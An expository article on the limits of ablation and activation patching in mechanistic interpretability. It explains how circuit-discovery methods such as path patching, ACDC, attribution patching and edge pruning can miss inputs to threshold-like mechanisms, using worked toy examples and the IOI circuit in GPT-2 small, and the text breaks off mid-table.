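# Limits of causal ablation for finding circuits and threshold-like mechanisms in neural networks

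## Circuits, thresholds and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, since the computation is learned in training and not written by a programmer. Researchers mainly do this by removing or replacing the contribution of an internal part of the network and observing the output. If the output changes, they count the part as involved in the behaviour. If it doesn't, they usually set the part aside. This can be a mistake when the network contains something like a thermostat, whose output stays the same over a wide range of inputs and then changes all at once.

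### How a transformer computes a score

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens in between as a running sum. For each token position the network holds a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer adds to this list twice. First comes attention, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of information from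 those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current one. Then comes an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), a block of simple units or neurons that transforms the stream at each position separately and adds its own result. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the step as an equation, here in words:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The logits are a linear function of the final sum, apart from one normalisation step that rescales it. Whatever a head adds to the sum at layer 5 is still there at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it. A head can therefore affect the logits directly, or indirectly through any later component that takes the stream as input. The additive form also makes intervention easy, since an experimenter can replace one term in the sum with another.

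A component is any part of the network whose output an experimenter can read and replace. It can be an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a learned feature. A learned feature is a direction in the network's internal numbers that a separate algorithm has extracted because the direction seems to track one property of the text. A component's activations are the values it produces on a given input. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour.

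Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, add the working condition that the set should be sparse and recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They acknowledge how much the result depends on the method. They extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five language models, and many of these had different connections but carried out the same computation. Referring to "the circuit for" a behaviour therefore overstates how unique a circuit is.

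### Why observation is not enough

Suppose a neuron is active on every prompt whose correct continuation is "Paris". It may help produce that answer, or it may respond to anything French without any later component using its output. In the second case, words in the prompt such as "Eiffel Tower" cause both the neuron's activity and the answer, but the neuron does not affect the answer. Similarly, a probe (a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations) can pick up a concept that the network never uses, as Zhao notes.

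Knowing what a component adds to the residual stream is also not enough to establish its role in a task. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, searched the weights of four language models for directions that raise or lower the scores of words for truth and falsity, then tested those directions on judging statements true or false. One or two neurons per model accounted for a little over half of the total effect. All the directions had looked relevant from the weights, but some of the rest did nothing in the unmodified model and others pushed it away from the correct verdict.

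To tell which components cause a behavior and which are only correlated with it, researchers have to intervene on the network. The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with a value meant to carry no information about the input, either zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. Zeros and averages can remove several kinds of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations on "The Colosseum is in" also encode that the sentence is English and that it states a fact about a location. If an activation is ablated, the output may change because any of this information was lost. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output on one input with its output on a chosen second input, so it tests only the effect of the differences between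 the two inputs.

### One patch, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the technique with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". Activation patching requires three runs of the same network.

In the clean run, the network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", and the experimenter stores the activations. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. For the patched run, the experimenter feeds in the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the output of one component, say one MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name, with the value stored from the Eiffel Tower run. Activations computed before that point are the same as in the corrupted run, and the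 network computes the later ones from the altered residual stream.

The usual measure is the logit difference: the score for the right answer minus the score for a competing one, here "Paris" minus "Rome", before conversion to probabilities. With invented numbers, the three runs might look like this:

| Run | Prompt | Replacement | Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The Eiffel Tower is in | none | +4 |
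| Corrupted | The Colosseum is in | none | −4 |
| Patched | The Colosseum is in | one MLP output, from the clean run | +1 |

The patch has moved the logit difference by 5, out of the 8 that separate the clean run from the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda report such results as a fraction:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.625

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The value can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it moves the result in the wrong direction.

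Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both cities' logits equally, such as a component that only signals that a place name comes next. The choice of prompts also determines which components patching can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, patching from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum prompt locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that encode the language. Patching cannot detect a component that behaves identically on both prompts, however much it contributes to the answer.

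The Eiffel Tower patch is an example of denoising, which puts clean activations into the corrupted run and tests whether a component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising goes the other way. It puts corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the component is needed to keep the behaviour. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define both precisely. Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one, and Y(a, M(a′)) for the output on the clean prompt with component M held at its corrupted value. Then:

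- denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Noising and denoising give the same measure of a component's effect when that effect simply adds to that of everything else. In general the two measures differ, because the rest of the network is in its corrupted state during denoising and in its clean state during noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each measure. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed by a single word. On a task of completing a two-digit year, where the prompts differed more, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

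### Four kinds of threshold mechanism

A threshold mechanism is a computation whose output barely changes until its combined input passes a certain level, and then changes sharply. The distance to threshold is the difference between the combined input and that level.

A saturating unit's output changes very little with its input once the output is near its limit. The logistic function, 1/(1+exp(−x)), is the standard example. Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising x from 5 to 6 increases it only from 0.993 to 0.998, so the unit is already saturated at 5.

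A switch has two output levels and almost nothing between them. If a thermostat is set to 19 degrees, the heating stays off as the room cools from 23 to 20, but comes on if the room cools another two degrees.

A gate blocks or permits the effect of something else, often a response that would otherwise happen by default. In a refrigerator, power is always available to the lamp, but the closed door keeps the lamp off. Replacing the bulb with a brighter one changes nothing while the door is shut, even though the bulb affects how brightly the refrigerator lights up when the door is open.

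Researchers have reported gates of this sort in language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar people and things suppress this default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) cites a similar default for Google's Gemma 2 but reports the reverse in its own experiments, where attempting an answer is the default and an invented answer appears when the fact is missing. Researchers therefore have to establish each model's default before looking for what blocks it.

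*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another candidate. Experimenters insert a concept's activation pattern into a model and ask the model whether it detects anything. Features associated with "no" answers are active without an insertion, and insertion suppresses them. The paper offers a connection between this suppression and the model's more assertive answers as a hypothesis.

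The fourth kind is a unit that needs at least k of its n inputs, like a committee of five that needs three votes to pass a motion. After a unanimous vote, changing any one member's vote would not change the result, even though the result depends entirely on the members' votes. The unit is an AND gate when k = n and an OR gate when k = 1. Heimersheim and Nanda work through both gates with two inputs. In the AND gate, noising either input changes the output, while denoising either one alone does nothing. The reverse is true of the OR gate. In a three-of-five unit, both noising and denoising a single input can leave the output unchanged.

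### Where a transformer can produce them

Any thresholds in a transformer must come from the nonlinear steps between additions to its running sum, because addition alone creates none. A transformer has several such steps.

The activation function inside each MLP neuron is the most obvious. A common one, ReLU, returns zero for any negative input and returns positive inputs unchanged. A neuron whose input rises from −3 to −1 outputs zero throughout. ReLU has a floor and no ceiling, but two neurons together can make a ceiling. If m is the number of active inputs, then

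ReLU(m − 2) − ReLU(m − 3)

equals 0 when m is 2 or less and 1 when m is 3 or more. One MLP layer with two neurons is thus enough to build the committee exactly. Some models use gated MLPs, in which one signal multiplies another. While the multiplier sits near zero, changes in the other signal have almost no effect.

Attention also uses a softmax, which turns each head's raw scores for the positions into weights that add up to 1. If a head attends to two positions and one score is 6 points higher, that position gets a weight of 0.998. Cutting the lead to 4 lowers the weight only to 0.982, but the same 2-point loss from a lead of 1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. Not every head operates near the maximum weight. Zhang and Nanda measured a group of heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name in sentences about two people, and these heads gave that name an average weight of 0.58 over 500 prompts.

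Normalisation, which is easier to overlook, rescales the residual stream to a roughly constant size before a layer takes its input from it. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study a simplified version in which a contribution a reaches the next component in proportion to a/√(κa² + ε), where κ and ε are positive constants. With both constants set to 1, a contribution of 1 arrives as 0.71, a contribution of 5 as 0.98, and a contribution of 10 as 0.995, so doubling an already large signal adds almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because, up to a variable scaling, it merges into the neighbouring weights. That simplification is reasonable for reading weights but riskier for interventions, because the variable scaling flattens the response.

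### The problem for interventions

An ablation or a patch measures how far the output moves from one operating point, set by the prompt. At that point, the other inputs to a threshold mechanism may be enough to keep the total on the same side of the threshold, so a null result does not rule out that the component feeds the mechanism and matters to the behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist. In its construction, every single patch flips the output and no single ablation does, because the output has a margin of 1 and each ablation removes only a half. A single non-zero result does not reveal the shape of the response either. Ahmad and colleagues observe that a deletion supplies only one point, which fits both a component that switches on at some level and one that responds in proportion. Most responses in their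 own experiments were close to proportional, so a threshold should be tested for rather than presumed. Patching more components one at a time does not remove the difficulty. Kadu and colleagues show that these patches reach only a narrow set of internal states, and that two accounts of a mechanism can agree on all of them and still disagree about what happens when two components change together.

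## Searching for a circuit by ablation and patching

A circuit search repeats the single patch across a whole network. The researcher chooses a behaviour, pairs of prompts and an output measure, then patches the components one by one. The researcher then traces which components feed the ones that matter, prunes the rest and tests what remains. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) distilled this workflow from several searches done by hand. The best known of these is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

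### Choosing the task, the measure and the components

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, which leaves no single plausible recipient. They measured the logit difference between the two names in the original prompts. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. Other tasks need different measures. For example, many continuations of "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" are correct, so researchers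 compare the total probability of the later years with that of the earlier ones.

The researcher must next choose how finely to divide the network. In GPT-2 small, a sweep over the attention layers takes 12 patched runs per pair of prompts, while a sweep over all heads takes 144. The researcher can start with the layers and then test only the heads inside those that show an effect, but a layer sweep can hide the effects of individual heads. Layer 10, for example, contains one head that raises the score of the right name and another that lowers it, so their effects partly cancel when the whole layer is patched. Wang and colleagues patched individual heads from the start.

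### Path patching

An ordinary patch on a head changes everything downstream, so it doesn't show which later component used the head's output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one connection, from a sender head to a receiver:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and on the random-name prompt, and store the activations of both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the random-name run and every other head held at its original output. Record the input that now reaches the receiver.
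3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

The MLP layers respond freely in step 2, so a "direct" connection here means one that doesn't pass through another head.

Wang and colleagues began at the end of the network, with the logits as the receiver. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend from the last position to "Mary", and a separate test confirmed that they copy what they attend to. Given a name, they put it among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers.

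Wang and colleagues then made the name movers the receivers. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and it collects values from the positions it attends to. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 influenced the name movers' queries. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to "John". The four heads pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Inverting both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. This change was almost exactly the sum of the changes from inverting each signal alone, so the tested settings gave no sign of a threshold at this step.

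Continuing backwards in this way produced seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role | Experiment that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output | Patching the path to the logits lowers the logit difference |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | The same patch raises the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name | Patching the path to the name movers' queries |
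| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first | Patching the paths to the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first | Patching the paths to the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Pass each word's identity to the next position | Patching the path to the induction heads' keys |
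| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing | Patching the path to the logits after removing the name movers |

The published circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. It leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues did not trace. The model still performed well when any single MLP layer other than the first was removed, but removing all the layers after the first destroyed its performance. Ablating the layers only one at a time would therefore have made nearly all of them look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues left open whether the layers have duplicate functions or combine in some other way.

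Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths through a network. The researcher declares some paths important, feeds a different input into all the others, and measures how far the output moves:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant paths replaced) / (average change with all paths replaced)

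They tried this on induction, the copying of whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, in a two-layer transformer. Their baseline was the effect of replacing all paths through the two induction heads. The standard account, in which one head marks the previous token and a later head attends to the mark, was qualitatively correct but explained only 28% of this effect. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads process the same tokens raised the figure to 49%. The method needs much more computation in deep networks, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

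### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating everything outside it. Write G for the whole network, C for the circuit, F for the average logit difference, and C \ K for the circuit with a set of components K removed. They set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness**: |F(G) − F(C)| should be small. The circuit alone should perform like the whole network.
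- **Completeness**: |F(C \ K) − F(G \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. The circuit and the network should respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality**: for every component v in the circuit there should be some K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Each component should matter in at least one setting.

A small threshold unit shows why faithfulness, completeness and minimality are all needed. A smooth version of the committee of five has output 1/(1+exp(−10(m−2.5))), where m is the sum of five inputs that are each 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. If F is the output itself and removed inputs are set to 0, a "circuit" of only three inputs gives 0.993, compared with 1.000 for the full unit. It is faithful to within 0.007, yet it omits two inputs that work exactly like the others. The completeness test reveals the omission, because removing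 one of the three inputs lowers the circuit's output to 0.007, while the full unit, with four inputs left, stays at 1.000. The minimality test shows that all five inputs belong, because removing any one of them from the full set barely changes the output, but removing it after two others are gone lowers the output from 0.993 to 0.007.

The IOI circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues could not test completeness on every subset of the circuit's 26 heads. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small discrepancies, but a search that built a subset one head at a time to maximise the discrepancy found one of 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. For minimality, they found a setting for each head in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. They also scored a simpler circuit without the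 backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so a search based on faithfulness alone would have selected it, even though it did much worse on completeness.

They also used the circuit to predict the model's failures. Since the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, a second mention of Mary should disrupt it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about John's gift, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the extra mention was of John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

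IOI has been the standard test case ever since. Most of the pruning methods below were tested on it, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applied the task to a network that is not a transformer. The circuit is now so familiar that language models can recite it, so an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that lists the circuit's groups and the numbers of individual heads, but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

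### What to put in place of a removed activation

All of these scores depend on the value that replaces a component's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information that later components need, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one, or put the network in a state that never arose in training.

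Zero is the simplest replacement for a head's output, but it is arbitrary. Later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant offset, and removing that offset can push a downstream unit across its threshold even if the head has no information about the task. The unit's total input falls if the head normally excites it and rises if the head normally inhibits it.

Replacing an activation with its mean over a set of prompts removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what is constant. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a mean over those prompts would have kept the repetition that the circuit detects. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the random-name sentences. Near a threshold, a mean tends to leave the unit's total between its usual "on" and "off" values, often without crossing the threshold.

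Resampling replaces a component's value with its value on another real input. The replaced components end up on whichever side of the threshold they were on for that input, so the outcome varies from draw to draw unless the researcher deliberately chooses corrupted prompts.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's activation with a constant chosen by gradient descent to best preserve the full model's outputs. It therefore tends to keep a downstream unit on the original side of its threshold if any constant can.

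The five-input unit makes the differences concrete. Suppose a researcher replaces three of its inputs during a clean run, with averages, samples and optimal constants all based on equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts:

| Replacement | Value of each replaced input | Sum m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 1.000 |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 0.007 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.000 |
| Resampled from one prompt | 1 or 0, equally often | 5 or 2 | 1.000 or 0.007 |
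| Optimal | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.000 |

Replacing three of the five inputs with the mean or the optimal constant has no visible effect on the unit. The same would be true on a corrupted run, where the sum would be 1.5 and the unit would stay off.

For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, Li and Janson found that the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. They interpret the excess loss from the other methods as spoofing, which fits their definition. But a low loss under optimal ablation shows only that the network can perform well with a well-chosen constant in place of the component's output. If there is a threshold downstream, the component may still take part in the computation.

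Faithfulness scores also depend on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier works and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then rescored the IOI circuit. Its published score of 87% came from replacing whole head outputs with means at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Replacing individual connections instead, which matches the circuit's definition more closely, gave a median well over 100%. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, ablating at all token positions lowered the scores further, and some combinations gave scores below 0%. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts also gave a higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages. Even under a fixed procedure, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage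 points, so a circuit with a good average score can still fail on many prompts.

Makou and colleagues also found that an evaluation can inflate the accuracy of their copying circuits by up to 85 percentage points if it preserves all outgoing connections of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros tests for a mechanism that includes the decision to output a name at all, while replacing them with their means tests for the choice of name once that decision is given.

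### Pruning automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so automated methods search over edges, the connections between components. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail Conmy and colleagues used. Automated methods use three families of algorithm.

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, removes edges from a network one at a time. It uses KL divergence to measure how much the pruned network's predictions differ from the full model's. KL divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

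1. Start with the full network and a cut-off τ.
2. Go to the output and replace one incoming edge with its value from the corrupted run.
3. If the KL divergence rises by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do this for every incoming edge, then move back to the earlier components and repeat.

On the task about the years of a war, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference. When it used KL divergence instead, it found them only at very small cut-offs.

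When ACDC is run on the five-input unit, with the output treated as a probability, it removes the first input it tests because the other four are enough. It also removes the second, which raises the KL divergence by only 0.007. Removing a third would raise it by about 5, so ACDC keeps the remaining three. These form the faithful but incomplete circuit described above, and the search order determines which three inputs it contains.

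**Gradient scoring.** ACDC needs a new run of the network for each edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which express how fast the measure L changes with each edge's activation e:

score = |(e on the corrupted run − e on the clean run) · ∂L/∂e|

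The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), ranks the edges by score and keeps the top k. It recovered the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, although its scores agreed only weakly with the true patching effects. The scores are also near zero for all five inputs of the saturated example unit. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it keeps.

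**Learned masks.** Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge a dial z between 0 and 1:

value passed on = z · (clean activation) + (1 − z) · (corrupted activation)

The network's own weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts all the dials together to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing as many dials as possible to 0. The algorithm then rounds each dial to 0 or 1. On a version of IOI with many templates, this produced equally faithful circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's. In CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 3.88 million edges, a circuit with 0.04% of the edges matched the full model on a logic task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) likewise found much smaller circuits with learned masks than with gradient scores.

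Adjusting the dials together accounts for combinations that one-at-a-time removal ignores. But the penalty on circuit size brings back the problem of missing inputs. In the five-input unit, any three inputs reproduce the output almost perfectly, so the penalty favours dropping the other two. A smaller circuit that is equally faithful is therefore not necessarily a better description of a threshold mechanism.

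### Searches in 2026

Many current searches start with gradient scores. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a typical example, scores edges in four models of up to 4 billion parameters using EAP-IG, a variant of EAP that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. It then increases the number of edges until the circuit reaches 85% faithfulness.

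Other work from the same year gives reasons not to rely on faithfulness alone. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method 30 times per task, using 100 prompts per run, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. Faithfulness sometimes ranked the worse of two circuits higher, so a search that selected by faithfulness would have rejected the better circuit even after finding it. For similar reasons, the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) scores circuits on six criteria, including whether discovery gives a stable result when repeated on fresh samples of the data.

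Circuits have also become finer-grained. Researchers had widely assumed that single neurons were too entangled to form small circuits, so they used learned features instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". The neurons were selected on 300 pairs of prompts and evaluated on 40 others. Using activations inside the MLP layer instead of the layer's output made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a scoring method that replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations before computing gradients, closed the remaining gap to learned features. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness scores.

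However, Arora and colleagues define completeness differently from Wang and colleagues. They ablate the whole circuit at once and check that the rest of the network can no longer do the task. The three-input circuit in the example unit would pass this check, because the two inputs it omits cannot activate the unit by themselves. A near-perfect score is therefore good evidence that the 200 neurons control the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other neurons that feed the same thresholds.

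Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ask whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task, and whether it belongs to that task in particular. They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task they took the top-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these. They then computed two quantities:

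- consistency = the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers
- specificity gap = the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop on that task when another task's circuit is ablated

| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
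| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP layers. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but hardly recur across prompts. A threshold unit could contribute to this low recurrence if different prompts activate different subsets of its inputs, but Li and Subramani did not test this. On IOI, however, ablating the task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This is less surprising given that the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, which a circuit of MLP neurons cannot include.

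Whether a circuit appears specific to a task also depends on whether the researcher removes the circuit or keeps only the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one instruction-tuned model, a circuit found on arithmetic had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on arithmetic but 0.04 on IOI, while the IOI circuit scored 1.06 on IOI and 0.15 on arithmetic. Two circuits can still share components that both tasks need, even if neither circuit is enough for the other's task.

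## Why changing one input to a threshold can show no effect

Most circuit searches change one component at a time and keep those that change the output. This procedure misses the inputs to the five-input unit from the previous section, whose output is 1/(1+exp(−10(m−2.5))) for a total input of m. It misses them in both directions of patching, even though they are the only cause of the unit's output.

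### The unit at every setting

| Inputs on (m) | Output |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99999999999 |
| 4 | 0.9999997 |
| 3 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.0000003 |
| 0 | 0.00000000001 |

Noising one input takes m from 5 to 4 and lowers the output by about 0.0000003. Denoising one input takes m from 0 to 1 and raises the output by the same amount. The effects of switching each input alone add up to about 0.0000015, but switching all five together changes the output by 1. Rounding may erase even these small effects. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with no value between about 0.996 and 1, so 0.9999997 rounds to exactly 1.

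Mean ablation hides the inputs' effect even more. Replacing four of the five inputs with their mean of 0.5 during a clean run gives m = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the output is still 0.993. A researcher could conclude from this that the unit hardly uses those four inputs. The output falls to 0.5 only when the fifth input is replaced too, which lowers m to 2.5.

### The rule for k of n inputs

The same reasoning works for any unit that needs at least k of its n inputs, if all of them are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one. Noising s inputs leaves n − s on, so the unit switches off only when n − s is less than k. The smallest set that reveals anything therefore has n − k + 1 members. Denoising s inputs turns the unit on only when s reaches k, so the smallest revealing set has k members. For five inputs:

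| Inputs needed (k) | Smallest revealing set, noising | Smallest revealing set, denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR) | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 (AND) | 1 | 5 |

If a unit activates when at least k of its n inputs are active, noising a single input changes its output only if k = n, and denoising a single input does so only if k = 1. For every k from 2 to n − 1, neither method detects the input's role. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising for AND gates and denoising for OR gates, which are the only possible cases with two inputs. With three inputs, a unit that needs two of them is missed by both methods.

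The effect of noising an input changes if the clean prompt turns on only some of the inputs. If exactly three of the five are on, noising any of those three lowers the output from 0.993 to 0.007. Noising either of the other two has no effect, because they are off in both runs. An input can therefore look essential on one prompt and irrelevant on another, depending on how close the clean run is to the threshold.

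Testing larger sets takes many runs when the researcher doesn't know which components belong together. Suppose the five inputs were attention heads in GPT-2 small. Noising each of the 144 heads separately takes 144 runs per pair of prompts, and none of these runs switches the unit off. Noising any of the 10,296 pairs of heads doesn't switch it off either. Only ten of the 487,344 sets of three heads switch the unit off when noised.

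Ranking components by their individual effects doesn't solve this problem. *FlyHack* (2026) measured the effect of each connection separately in ten models based on the wiring of a fly's visual system. It then kept only the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the model could still identify the direction of moving patterns. The models needed a median of 320 out of 604 connections. Thresholds are only one possible reason, but the result shows that even a complete list of individual effects can be a poor guide to which components suffice together.

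### What edge-by-edge pruning keeps

Pruning does somewhat better, because it leaves earlier removals in place while it tests the next edge. But ACDC keeps only the three inputs of the five-input unit that it tests last, which are 3, 4 and 5 if it tests them in order, or 1, 2 and 3 if it tests them in reverse. There are ten possible results, and each input appears in six of them, so under random orders each input would appear in 60% of searches. Different searches could therefore return different circuits for the same unit.

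Conmy and colleagues demonstrated the two-input version in a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads feed an MLP that computes OR. ACDC pruned the first input it tested and kept the other. A learned-mask method also found only one input, along with some unnecessary nodes, and a gradient-based method found neither input.

In general, pruning by noising keeps k of the n inputs, which means all of them for an AND gate and one for an OR gate. Those it keeps are always real inputs, so the mistake is treating the removed ones as irrelevant.

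### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, try to recover the missing inputs by running each search in both directions. They distinguish three ways in which several sending components can act on one receiver:

- **AND gate**: the receiver affects the output only while every sender is active.
- **OR gate**: the receiver keeps its effect as long as at least one sender is active.
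- **ADDER gate**: each sender supplies part of the effect, so removing one sender reduces it and removing all of them eliminates it.

Noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates. An edge found only by noising is therefore classed as AND, one found only by denoising as OR, and one found by both as ADDER. The combined search takes at most twice as much compute as the original, whereas testing every combination of N components would take 2^N runs.

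The comparison works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit was too small to include, and the comparison will misclassify them as AND. In their tests, the best ratio of noising to denoising edges was between 1.03 and 1.12, so they used equal numbers of edges.

The gates also explain why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. The smallest faithful circuit needs all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the network destroys the behaviour, and the smallest such circuit needs all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate. A search for a small, faithful circuit will therefore discard OR edges that a complete circuit needs, even when the search works as intended.

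They tested the method on GPT-2 small. For IOI, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured how much of the receiver's effect on the output remained, in KL divergence:

| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
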